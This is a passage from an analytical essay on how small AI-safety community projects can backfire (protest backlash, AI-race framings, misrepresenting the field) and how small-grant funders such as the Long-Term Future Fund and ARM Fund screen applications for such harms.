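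There is little direct evidence on AI protests. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab asked for money to run message experiments because there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. Its later British trial filled part of the gap, but it compared written accounts of harms, not protests.

### What a single survey misses

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions once, soon after they read something, so they can't show how long any damage lasts. Social Change Lab polled nationally representative samples just before, just after and six months after a 2023 protest by the group Animal Rising at the Grand National, a British horse race. Its report, *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, found that just after the protest, the more people had heard about it, the worse their attitudes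 towards animals were. Taken alone, that result would suggest the protest had backfired. Six months later the link had gone and overall attitudes had improved, although the researchers stress that other causes could explain the improvement.

Harm can also go undetected because it develops slowly. Party loyalties form over years as politicians take sides, and an experiment that shows headlines to one person at a time can't reproduce that process. Averages can hide harm too. If a campaign makes one party's voters more sympathetic and the other's less so by the same amount, the average effect is zero, even though half the audience has become harder to reach. In the University of Pennsylvania survey, white and Republican respondents were more likely than Black, Hispanic and Democratic respondents to say that disruptive protest lowered their support.

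A direct test would need two stages. Researchers would give one randomly chosen group a poor message and another group nothing, wait some months, then give everyone the same good message and compare the responses. None of the experiments above did this. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the response rate from 10 to 7 percent, as in the donor example, would require about 1,350 people in each group at the second stage. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 percent would require about 13,500. The groups would need to be larger at the start, because many people would drop out during the wait.

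Such an experiment is impossible with the audiences where a poisoned well would do the most harm. The British House of Commons has 650 members, too few to detect even the larger fall, and it would be unethical to give half of them a bad briefing on purpose. Evidence is most likely to come from the staff who arrange legislators' meetings, who may remember which groups they stopped inviting and whether they then turned away others on the same subject.

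## Hazardous framings and misrepresentation of the field

A hazardous framing presents AI risk in a way that prompts harmful action, for example by urging a country to race its rivals. Misrepresentation gives newcomers or outsiders a false or poor picture of what the field thinks and does. Audiences often like projects that do either, so a founder can't rely on good feedback to rule them out. A legislator who leaves a briefing convinced will probably welcome the next group that wants to talk about AI, but the briefing can still do harm if it leads the legislator to do something dangerous or to misunderstand what AI safety researchers believe.

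### Information hazards

In 2011 Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The EA Forum's reference entry on the unforeseen bad effects of trying to do good, *Accidental harm*, lists information hazards and the unilateralist's curse as related ideas. An example that 80,000 Hours takes from Bostrom involves both. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences or build a weapon, and any one of the scientists can publish it.

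Few community projects have secrets like that. They are more likely to create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, where the facts are already public and the danger comes from pointing them out. Someone who wants to do harm has too many possibilities to investigate, and experts' alarm shows which ones are worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours describes a newcomer who learns that a technology could serve as a weapon and raises public awareness, hoping that policymakers will develop countermeasures. The publicity may also alert people who would use the weapon.

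Bostrom also describes evocation hazards, in which the way information is presented triggers a harmful reaction that the content alone would not. Hazardous framings usually combine this with an attention hazard. For example, a speaker can tell officials that AI may become extremely powerful and that several countries are developing it. Officials may think of joint safety testing if the speaker presents this as a shared danger, or of a crash programme if the speaker presents it as a prize for whichever country gets there first. Partly false framings can also do harm, although Bostrom's definition of information hazards covers only true information. Secrecy is no remedy because the facts are already public, so a speaker can only choose what to emphasise and what to explain alongside it.

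### How a pitch about advantage could speed up development

The race framing borrows from the literature on AI risk Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the military advantage that supporters of a large American AI project hope for as equivalent to Bostrom's concept. Campaigners have a reason to mention it, because human extinction may sound remote to a defence official, while preventing a rival from gaining an advantage is part of the job. But the official may then accept the claim that AI will be powerful and ignore the claim that nobody knows how to control it.

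An invented example shows how this could start a race that neither side wants. Two countries must each decide whether to race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or hold back. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 6 | 3 |

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to race to build AI. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets only 6, because its advantage comes with a risk of losing control of the AI, and the one that holds back gets 0. If one country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 6 on average and racing is worth 4.8. Now suppose a briefing wrongly persuades its officials that the rival is probably racing already, and their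 estimate falls to 40 percent. Holding back is then worth 4 and racing 4.2, so the country races. The rival sees this and races too, which makes the briefing's claim true and leaves each country with 3 instead of 10.

A pitch can also change how large the prize looks. Suppose officials come to believe that racing alone is worth 12, because it would bring permanent dominance at little risk. Racing then seems better to them whatever they expect the rival to do, so reassuring them about the rival would no longer help.

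*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. It starts from the assumption that makes racing attractive, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That prospect would give rivals reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage would also exist only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, the concentration of power could destroy the democratic institutions that the project was meant to protect. A speaker who gives officials only the opening assumption is therefore arguing for a race, even though the full argument is a case against racing.

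Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner of such a race might not gain a decisive advantage, and that racing would increase nuclear instability and make safety research less effective. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

### Warnings and evidence

Since at least 2018, researchers have warned about describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of race rhetoric separately from the risks of an actual race. They thought both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely.

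Talk of an AI race is now routine in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at most cognitive tasks. It also quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but that an American race could provoke it to do so.

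The clearest evidence of an effect concerns regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American politicians invoking competition with China to argue for light rules at home, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz contrasting innovation with "European-style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a website financed by Andreessen Horowitz used the same argument against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. It also describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, held just as the American government published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

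It is harder to show that the race framing has sped up development. Transformer notes that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to move fast, and a company that dislikes a safety bill would find another argument against it if it could not cite competition with China. Nobody knows how different American policy would have been without talk of a race.

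The warnings also come from a small group of writers. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote two of the other works. The agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the events they describe are on the public record.

### Whether officials need any help

Officials may adopt the race framing without being influenced by people worried about AI risk. According to Transformer, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence contractors and technology companies soon used those fears for their own purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead.

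The Trump administration is further evidence that the race framing doesn't depend on the beliefs about AI that safety advocates spread. Several of its officials reject the idea that AGI is close, yet they kept the framing and changed the meaning of winning from reaching AGI first to having the world use American technology.

However, people connected with AI safety seem to have influenced one version of it. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT, Washington policy circles took up the idea that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep a lasting lead. It links this idea to several research institutes and individuals. Two of the institutes received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and one of the people behind the Biden administration's controls on chip exports had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer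 discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. It had little to gain from publishing this part of the story, which makes the account more credible.

Some of those people would deny that they did harm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should keep a lead in powerful AI and use it to bring other countries into an alliance on favourable terms. If he is right, slowing China while building quickly at home is the safer course. Experts disagree about whether this framing is hazardous or sound advice, and a funder who refuses a project because of its framing takes a side in that dispute.

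The harm that a small project could do by describing AI as a race depends on whether its audience already sees it that way. A local organiser who tells a congressional office about the AI race adds almost nothing to what its staff hear every week. The same talk could matter more in a country whose government has not settled on a view, and China is the most important case. Transformer found that China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the country's economic planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity. An outreach project or translation that introduced Chinese officials to the idea of decisive advantage could help to create the rival that Americans fear. This is another reason, besides those Todd gives, not to rush to translate the field's core texts into Chinese.

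Speakers can't avoid the subject of AI's power altogether, because officials won't see why AI is dangerous unless they understand that it may become very capable. But speakers can also explain that a country could win the race to build such an AI and still lose control of it.

### How a simplified version comes to represent a field

Misrepresentation often begins with an honest attempt to simplify. Suppose a research result goes from a paper to a course, then to a local group's summary, then to a video, and finally to a viewer's memory. If an important caveat has an 80 percent chance of surviving each step, it has only a 41 percent chance of surviving all four.

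The simplest account of the field also tends to reach the most people. If 200 people take a thirty-hour course and 20,000 others watch a ten-minute summary, 99 percent of the combined audience knows only the summary. The quality of the course therefore has little effect on what most of them think people in the field believe.

A good simplification can still do more for the field than a careful paper that few people read. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who made videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Habryka, who wrote up the grant, noted that Miles presented alignment as a set of technical problems, avoided making it political and often asked researchers which ideas needed a better explanation. Habryka also expected Miles not to act unilaterally.

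Mediocre work can misrepresent a field without containing any errors. 80,000 Hours points out that when a field is new, any paper may be somebody's introduction to it, so a series of minor papers can put off the most promising graduate students. Habryka had a similar worry about AI Safety Camp, a programme where aspiring researchers collaborate online and then meet in person. He thought it might become the main place for alignment work in Europe, and that low quality could then cause lasting problems there. A colleague at CEA added that unusually talented participants might form a low opinion of AI safety from the people they met. The fund still recommended $25,000, because Europe had few such opportunities and past participants had mostly given good feedback.

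This concern can turn into a way of enforcing one opinion. In the same round, Habryka considered a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka doubted that this line of research would lead to much, and worried that it might dilute the field with dubious philosophical assumptions. He recommended the grant because he admired Turner's independent thinking, clear writing and habit of asking for feedback early. But he thought he would not have recommended it, or at least not such a large sum, if researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work. He doubted whether Turner's ideas were right, not whether Turner would describe other people's ideas accurately. An evaluator can check whether a course describes the main positions accurately, but judging whether an unusual research idea represents the field badly requires knowing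 who is right, and in a young field nobody may know.

### Why early choices persist

A poor first impression matters less if it is easy to replace. 80,000 Hours never quite lost its association with earning to give, and the association spread to the wider effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours attributes the persistence of first impressions to short attention spans, journalists' reliance on earlier coverage, and factors involving the people inside a movement.

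Names are hard to change. 80,000 Hours believes it would struggle to abandon the term "effective altruism" even if it came to dislike it. The name already appears in books, job titles and the names of organisations, and anyone who adopted a new one would have to keep explaining that it meant the same thing. A translator who chooses the first word for "alignment" in another language may create the same difficulty.

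Recruitment can also make an early description of a group hard to change. A group that announces what it believes attracts people who agree, and they are less likely to want a change. If a movement becomes known for sending graduates into finance, those who want to work in finance will join it, while those who would rather do research may look elsewhere. The membership then seems to confirm the early description. Organisations also find it hard to dismiss colleagues or give up a strategy, even after they recognise the mistake.

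These effects are strongest when a field is small and most people have no view of it. 80,000 Hours also warns that they are easy to miss, because nobody sees how a different choice would have turned out. Its own experience is evidence that early choices can last, but one organisation's account of its regrets can't show how often they do, since other early choices may have faded without anyone writing about them.

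### The books for olympiad winners

The Long-Term Future Fund's hardest case in April 2019 was an application for $28,000 to buy copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. The applicant wanted to give them to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The organisers had agreed orally to hand them out as prizes. About 650 people would receive copies, at roughly $43 per person.

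Habryka based his recommendation on how the book affects readers, whether olympiad contestants were a good audience for it, and whether the team could carry out the plan. He observed that many leading people in the community, including some of the fund's own grantees and managers, had come to it through the book. He thought readers picked up the characters' habits of forming hypotheses, testing them and changing their minds. He considered the contestants exceptionally able and young enough to change their plans. Because they were minors, he was glad the applicant was working through institutions experienced in protecting them.

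He called the team the weakest part of the argument, since he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement. But he thought the possible harm was relatively limited, and he was reassured that the team was coordinating with SPARC, a programme that gave similar books to similar students, and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of the novel. The organiser of the Russian printing later denied that his own team had been involved.

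Commenters on the fund's post objected mostly to the cost. One argued there was no evidence that this was the best use of the money, and that shorter material about AI or effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant than some 2,000 pages of fiction. Others objected to the lack of information about the applicant or thought the book needed a professional editor. Habryka replied that trying to recruit school pupils into a movement would be wrong, and that a book about thinking clearly was better for them than advocacy. The olympiad organisers also wanted this particular book, so the fund couldn't substitute another.

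His reply addresses the commenters' suggestion of more direct material better than it addresses the worry about misrepresentation. The applicant had offered to include a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality. Without the leaflet, most recipients would probably have seen an odd but generous prize and not connected it with any field. If it had been included, a long piece of fan fiction would have introduced some of the world's best young mathematicians to the movement. Some would have loved the story, but others might have decided that the movement was childish.

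The evidence that the book works also comes from people it had already won over. Suppose that 200 of the 650 recipients read it, and that four of them later join the field while twenty find it off-putting. A grantmaker who asks colleagues how they got involved will hear from people like the four but not from people like the twenty. Managers who had joined the field through the book were likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement added little evidence.

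The fund recommended the grant, but its parent body, CEA, never ruled on it. According to EA Funds, a private donor decided to pay for the books while CEA was still considering the grant, so the project went ahead without the fund's money. The most likely bad outcome was that most of the $28,000 worth of books would go unread, which would have achieved little but hurt no one. There was a small but real chance of net harm, and the leaflet was the part of the plan that most deserved a second look.

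### Comparing the three harms

Poisoning the well, hazardous framing and misrepresentation call for different kinds of caution because they differ in how soon the harm appears, whether it is reversible, and whether an evaluator could have foreseen it. The table's entries are judgements about typical cases.

| | Poisoning the well | Hazardous framing | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does the harm show? | Within months, if later founders compare their refusals | After years, and often only once policy has changed | After years, when newcomers repeat the mistake |
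| Can anyone reverse it? | Often, unless the audience is small and closed | Rarely, once rival countries have responded | Partly, but less as names and recruits accumulate |
| Could an evaluator foresee it? | Partly, by knowing the audience and who else plans to approach it | Often, from the text of the pitch | Partly, by checking the materials for accuracy |

The harm from a hazardous framing takes the longest to show, because the audience approves of the framing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their warning in 2017, and the congressional commission recommended its crash programme in 2024. A pilot during those years would not have shown a problem, since officials who found a race briefing useful would have given it good feedback. A founder can catch a misrepresentation much sooner by asking people at the end of a course to explain what AI safety researchers believe.

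Individual policies are easier to reverse than the framing behind them. The Trump administration dropped much of its predecessor's approach to AI but kept describing AI as a race. Reversal also becomes harder once a second country has reacted, because whoever made the original mistake can't undo that country's decisions. By contrast, the backfire experiments and focus groups on AI messages suggest that many people who have dismissed one warning will still listen to another.

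A critic can be right that early press coverage may define a project but wrong about who sought the coverage. In a comment on the April 2019 post, Habryka worried that the founders of the EA Hotel, which gave free accommodation in Blackpool to people working on effective altruism projects, had been too eager for publicity. He thought that whoever speaks to the media first shapes the story for everyone. The founder replied that *The Economist* had published an article against his wishes while he was on holiday, that a reporter from *The Times* had arrived unannounced, and that he had since turned down about twenty requests. Habryka then withdrew most of the criticism, though he still thought that something had gone wrong.

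Evaluators are best placed to spot a hazardous framing because they can read the slides before anyone gives the talk, but they may share the framing. In Transformer's account, some of the people who brought the idea of a decisive race to Washington came from the institutions that a small funder would normally ask for advice. A reviewer from the same circle might have found nothing wrong with the pitch, so the funder would have needed advice from someone who disagreed with that circle about China.

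## How small-grant funders screen for harm

A funder that wants a second opinion from outside its usual circle has to seek one out, often within a few weeks. One evaluator normally handles each application, deciding how worried to be and whom to ask. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, though he has low confidence in the figure.

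### The form and the first reading

The evaluator starts with the founder's own account of the project. EA Funds' managers have asked applicants for the project's path to impact, a CV, the names of the people involved and any confidential information. CEA also relies on references when it funds effective altruism groups. In its application form, *Funding Approved Organizer*, CEA calls references particularly useful if they come from people in the movement whose work its staff are likely to know. It may contact people it already knows without telling the applicant first. Praise from a familiar referee is easier to interpret, but such referees often share the evaluator's sources and mistakes.

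Forms also cover who else may read the application. Open Philanthropy let applicants say whether it could share their materials with other funders. On an older form, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) reserved the right to show applications to any evaluator it enlisted and to other funders that might be interested.

Funders reject many applications on a first reading. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch Zhang, a part-time manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he would not be surprised if the fund rejected more than half at this stage because they had no plausible story for how they would improve the long-term future. The fund's acceptance rates for 2022 and early 2023, calculated with and without these rejections, imply that the share was closer to a quarter.

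According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund used the same scale, and its threshold rose from about 2 to 2.9. The managers of Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* decide by simple majority instead.

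A funding threshold well above zero screens out some harmful projects, although its main purpose is to save money for better ones. An evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 will approve a project worth −1 in 16 percent of cases if any positive estimate is enough, but in only 2 percent if the estimate must exceed +1. The higher threshold helps much less when the evaluator knows little about the subject. If the errors are three times as large, the two figures are 37 and 25 percent.

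Fund managers who read the investigator's assessment before scoring will tend to repeat its mistakes. The Long-Term Future Fund used a mixture of independent voting and discussion in its 2019 round, which gives a manager who alone has doubts a better chance of recording them before hearing the others' opinions.

ARM Fund says it is most concerned about work that could speed up AI progress considerably, leaving less time to prepare, and work that could contribute to "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and leads people to worry less. It also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or make honest discussion harder. The usual harms of community projects, such as a course misrepresenting the field or a talk annoying legislators, would have to be considered under its broader criterion of effects on the field's health.

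How closely evaluators look for such problems depends on how much time they have. A manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, once guessed that its managers spent about an hour per $10,000 granted, and more if a grant was large, complex or potentially harmful. At that rate, a $25,000 pilot would get about two and a half hours. Zhang thinks most borderline applications don't deserve more time, because they would not achieve much either way. Others are borderline because they could do either a lot of good or a lot of harm, and these can be worth a closer look if it is likely to settle the matter.

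### References and outside specialists

In 2023 Zhang described applications that he had seen a central grantmaker reject. He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. He chose the examples partly because they bear on downside risk, so they are better evidence of how evaluators find problems than of how often problems occur.

Specialist advice was decisive in two of the cases. In one, an academic proposed research on existential safety in a field none of the fund's managers knew. By asking around, Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him the supposedly new idea was a common line of inquiry. In the other, an applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the perspective of an academic discipline the field had neglected. An acquaintance in that general area, whom Zhang's colleagues could vouch for, told him the applicant's published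 work lacked rigour by the discipline's standards.

In other cases the evaluators relied on applicants' past conduct. Some applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant and had not explained why. Others had produced mediocre work, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason for rejection on his list. When a colleague mentioned rumours about one applicant, Zhang investigated and found enough concerns about the person's character or integrity that he would not recommend a grant. His examples of such concerns include credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and harm to colleagues.

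Specialists are good at checking claims about research, but for a summer camp or a video channel the main uncertainty is usually the founder. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a July 2026 post, lists three questions: whether the applicant is the right person for the project, how competent they are, and how strongly people who have worked with them endorse them. Zhang reports that when the fund rejects a project it has seriously considered, the reason is usually the applicant or their fit with the project. Outsiders often conclude that the fund won't support a certain cause or region, when in fact it has not yet had a suitable applicant.

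The people who know an applicant best are often friends or colleagues, so excluding everyone with a connection would lose much of the evidence. Zhang at first withdrew from decisions over even small conflicts of interest. He later decided to withdraw if he had a romantic relationship with the applicant, very probably if they shared an employer or a home, and probably if they were close friends. For other connections, he disclosed the relationship and took part. Evaluators also have to allow for applicants who mislead them, though Hazell met fewer of these than he expected.

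### Adverse selection

An evaluator who likes an application should ask why nobody else has funded the project. Projects still seeking money tend to be worse than they look because other funders have already turned them down. This is called adverse selection. Insurers face a similar problem when the people most eager to buy a policy are those who know they are likely to claim.

The effect is strongest when other funders know something the evaluator doesn't. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff say one of their advantages is special access to private information about grantees.

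How much weight an evaluator should give another funder's rejection also depends on how many good projects that funder rejects. In an invented example, an evaluator judges from their own reading that a project has a 75 percent chance of being worth funding, and another funder rejects 90 percent of projects that are not.

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that the project is worth funding |
|---|---|
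| The other funder never saw it | 75% |
| The other funder has not funded it, and there is a 60% chance that it saw it (it rejects half of all good projects) | 69% |
| The other funder rejected it (it rejects half of all good projects) | 63% |
| The other funder rejected it (it rejects a fifth of all good projects) | 40% |

AI safety funders reject or delay many good projects. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving turn down plausible proposals, or leave them in a queue for too long, because it had too few staff to evaluate them. Tom Barnes, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, calls the process extremely noisy and warns applicants against reading too much into one decision. Zhang adds that a funder that didn't fund a project may never have seen the application, or may have rejected it for bad reasons or for reasons that don't matter to a new funder. It may also have had good reasons,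 and the new funder can't easily tell which.

The simplest way for a funder to learn whether and why others have rejected a project is to ask them. In one case, Zhang asked why another grantmaker had rejected an applicant and learned of serious doubts about the project leader's professional competence, which mattered more because the field was sensitive. In another case, several donors told a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would have done so, only more slowly. The manager checked and found that the fund had already rejected some of the projects, and he doubted that some of the others would have passed.

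Those donors could have asked the fund for its opinion, but its slow responses made guessing tempting. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023), by the fund's former chair, its median response time was 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and its mean response time was 54 days across its whole history.

Too much caution can also do harm, and Zhang gives an example from his own grantmaking. He had minor concerns about an applicant's history and had started to investigate when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without making the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He could learn this only because someone else had funded the applicant, since an unfunded project produces no results that could prove an evaluator wrong.

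Adverse selection resembles the unilateralist's curse, because in both cases an agent's decision matters most when everyone else has held back. But the curse can occur even when all the agents are equally well informed, while adverse selection is most serious when an earlier funder knows something a later one doesn't, such as that the applicant broke a contract. Adverse selection also affects harmless projects, where the donor loses only money.

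The remedies also differ. A later funder can often correct for adverse selection by asking earlier funders what they know. If the earlier funders have no extra information and just think less of the project, the later funder still has to decide how much weight to give their opinion.

Zach Stein-Perlman gives similar advice to new grantmakers in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026). He calls adverse selection extremely important and treats it mostly as a form of the winner's curse, because a grant makes a difference only if nobody else would have made it. He recommends checking with grantmakers and experts who might have new information, though they can't always share their reasons. He also advises being wary of any plan that amounts to giving a questionable person power and hoping for the best.

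He uses an example to suggest how much effort funders should spend on screening. Suppose $1 million would otherwise go to a project that produces a dollar of value for each dollar spent. Moving the money to a project ten times as good gains $9 million in value, while keeping it out of one half as good saves only $500,000. He therefore tells grantmakers to spend most of their effort finding or creating excellent projects.

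Neither of these projects does harm, however. If the weak project would do $2 million in damage, not funding it would save $3 million, six times as much as before. Stein-Perlman similarly thinks funders who are short of evaluators should sometimes back projects after little investigation, but should be careful if the downside could go beyond wasted money. He acknowledges that many of his points come from reasoning, not experience.

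### How much risk to accept

ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with "a sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". Evaluators can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently high" or "large", but the fund clearly doesn't intend to reject every project that might do harm.

A rule like that would leave the Long-Term Future Fund with almost nothing to fund. In 2023 a potential donor told the fund he feared that AI safety funding was speeding up AI development, and Zhang replied that he couldn't promise the fund did more good than harm. He didn't think any longtermist action could have more than about a 60 or 70 percent chance of being net positive, because each depends on a long chain of assumptions that he saw no reliable way to check. In the same discussion, another commenter listed eight ways a grant for promising research could backfire, such as drawing other researchers away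 from better work or preventing a small accident that would have alarmed the world in time.

Zhang responds by considering many small bets. Suppose a funder backs 100 projects, each with a 65 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 35 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected total is 30 units of good. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance of net harm is only about one in a thousand. But projects that rely on the same worldview can fail together, and if all 100 did so, the chance of net harm would be 35 percent. Zhang adds that one unexpectedly bad grant could cancel the gains from all the good ones, and he warns readers not to trust his exact probabilities.

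A funder who accepts this argument has to judge the size of the possible harm as well as its likelihood. Little is at stake with a reading group, so a funder can support many after a short check. A campaign aimed at a national legislature could cancel the benefits of dozens of reading groups, so it deserves most of the evaluator's time.

Funders can also change a risky plan instead of refusing it. Hazell says grantmakers can ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and shrink another, or they can shorten the grant or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. A funder could have paid for the olympiad winners' books on condition that the applicant left out the leaflet.

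Funders have little record of the harm their past grants did, so it is hard for them to learn how much risk to accept. Zhang admitted in 2023 that the Long-Term Future Fund had not tracked such harm well and could not list its ten worst grants, though it was working on this. Barnes says that the EA Infrastructure Fund has no process for evaluating past grants, only informal information such as a short form for grantees. Outside reviews offer some reassurance. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and chose to rely on it, and expects to review the successor fund in early 2027.

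### The host charity's own risks

Once ARM Fund's managers approve a grant, other reviewers check matters outside the managers' expertise, especially charity law. Almost all approved grants pass this review. Open Philanthropy also required legal checks before it paid a grant. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers could recommend grants but not make them. CEA, the fund's host charity, then ran its own checks on their recommendations.

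A legal check that rejects almost nothing can still influence which projects get money. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were comfortably within what CEA could do, according to the closing statement from EA Funds, but its outgoing head still came to take the charity's risks into account when choosing which applications to consider. Applications that an evaluator avoids for this reason never reach the legal check, so they aren't counted as rejections.

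This problem affects small grants to individuals most, because the legal work doesn't shrink in proportion to the sum. *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* reports that the fund distributed $12 million to more than 250 small projects in 2022 and had to follow nonprofit law in several countries. According to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund prioritized registered American and British charities in 2025, after a pause in grantmaking. Individuals could still apply but had to wait longer.

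The host's legal risk is a poor measure of how much harm a project might do. A translator who works alone in another country may cause a lot of paperwork but no harm, while a registered charity that gives legislators an alarming and mistaken briefing may cause no paperwork. Reputational risk is a better guide, since an outreach project that embarrasses CEA may well embarrass the whole field. But accurate work on an unpopular subject may also embarrass a host charity.

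Other funders can make some of the grants that a host avoids. Zhang says legal or public relations concerns stopped the Long-Term Future Fund from making a small number of grants he liked, and that a manager tried to introduce the most promising applicants to other funders. Lightcone Commons can pay individuals, companies and American nonprofits that lobby. EA Funds says legally awkward grants remain within the scope of its new fund, and that it is working with CEA on simpler procedures for them. A funder who hears that somebody else rejected a project should therefore ask whether the reason was legal, because a legal obstacle is little evidence of the project's quality.

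### What the applicant hears

Rejected applicants seldom get much feedback. Zhang likes giving it but decided that detailed comments are rarely worth a grantmaker's time. Changing someone's plans usually takes several conversations, and those seldom turn a rejected project into an excellent one. Quick comments can also do harm, because applicants may take them too seriously when they come from a potential funder.

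He gives further reasons for not publishing the grounds for rejections. The grounds may include private information and take time to write up. Publishing them can also look like an attack on somebody with less power and deter promising people from applying. Other funders might copy a judgement that was highly subjective.

Zhang also says that most rejections have nothing to do with harm. The main reason is that the evaluator doesn't expect the results to justify the cost. A founder who receives a standard rejection can't tell whether the evaluator expected harm, doubted the founder's ability or preferred other projects. If the evaluator did expect harm, the founder may take the plan to the next funder without knowing about that concern.

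Funders could tell applicants in one sentence when they see no risk of harm. But if they did so routinely, applicants who weren't told this would infer that the funder saw a risk, and the funder would have to be ready to explain it. Funders can avoid this problem by discussing their concerns privately with each other, but then the founder has no chance to correct a mistake. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports with examples of what its new fund supported and why. These will help applicants see what the fund values, but not why it rejected their applications.

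### The criticism that funders judge informally

Jason Green-Lowe published a detailed criticism of these methods in June 2025. He had run the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the United States Congress for AI safety laws until it ran out of money. He had a personal interest in the matter, because all five of the large AI safety funders he approached had declined to fund the center.

He had earlier spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, using a written scoring system whose final scores everyone could see. A rehousing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He found no such system at the AI safety funders, and could not identify anyone on their AI safety staff who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He argues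 that without written criteria, evaluators drift towards what they know, which is research rather than political advocacy. He would let evaluators overrule a score if they explained why.

One Long-Term Future Fund manager said that no functional fund had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe pointed to several foundations that do. The manager also said the fund deliberately included people with different principles. A grantmaker worried that applicants would chase targets, for example by holding hundreds of meetings with unimportant congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings.

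Funders have also found it hard to make numerical estimates. Another manager once suggested measuring projects by how many "micro-dooms" they prevent per dollar, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. He later decided that accurate estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. A reply in *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) includes a guess that managers made explicit calculations for 5 to 20 percent of grants. Stein-Perlman relies heavily on such calculations himself, but thinks most people's calculations are much worse than their intuition.

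A better reply follows from Green-Lowe's own argument that AI governance gives funders too little feedback to learn which grants succeeded. Unlike occupied apartments, averted catastrophes can't be counted, so nobody could check whether the points in an AI scoring system measured the right things. The system might just turn the evaluators' existing preferences into numbers.

This reply is weaker against a written checklist for harm. An evaluator doesn't need a points system to ask whether another funder has refused the project, who else hopes to approach the same audience, and whether the founder could undo the work. A written list would make evaluators ask these questions even about applicants they like. Open Philanthropy's published criteria included whether applicants were aware of potential risks, but Green-Lowe found nothing about this in its rejection letter to him.

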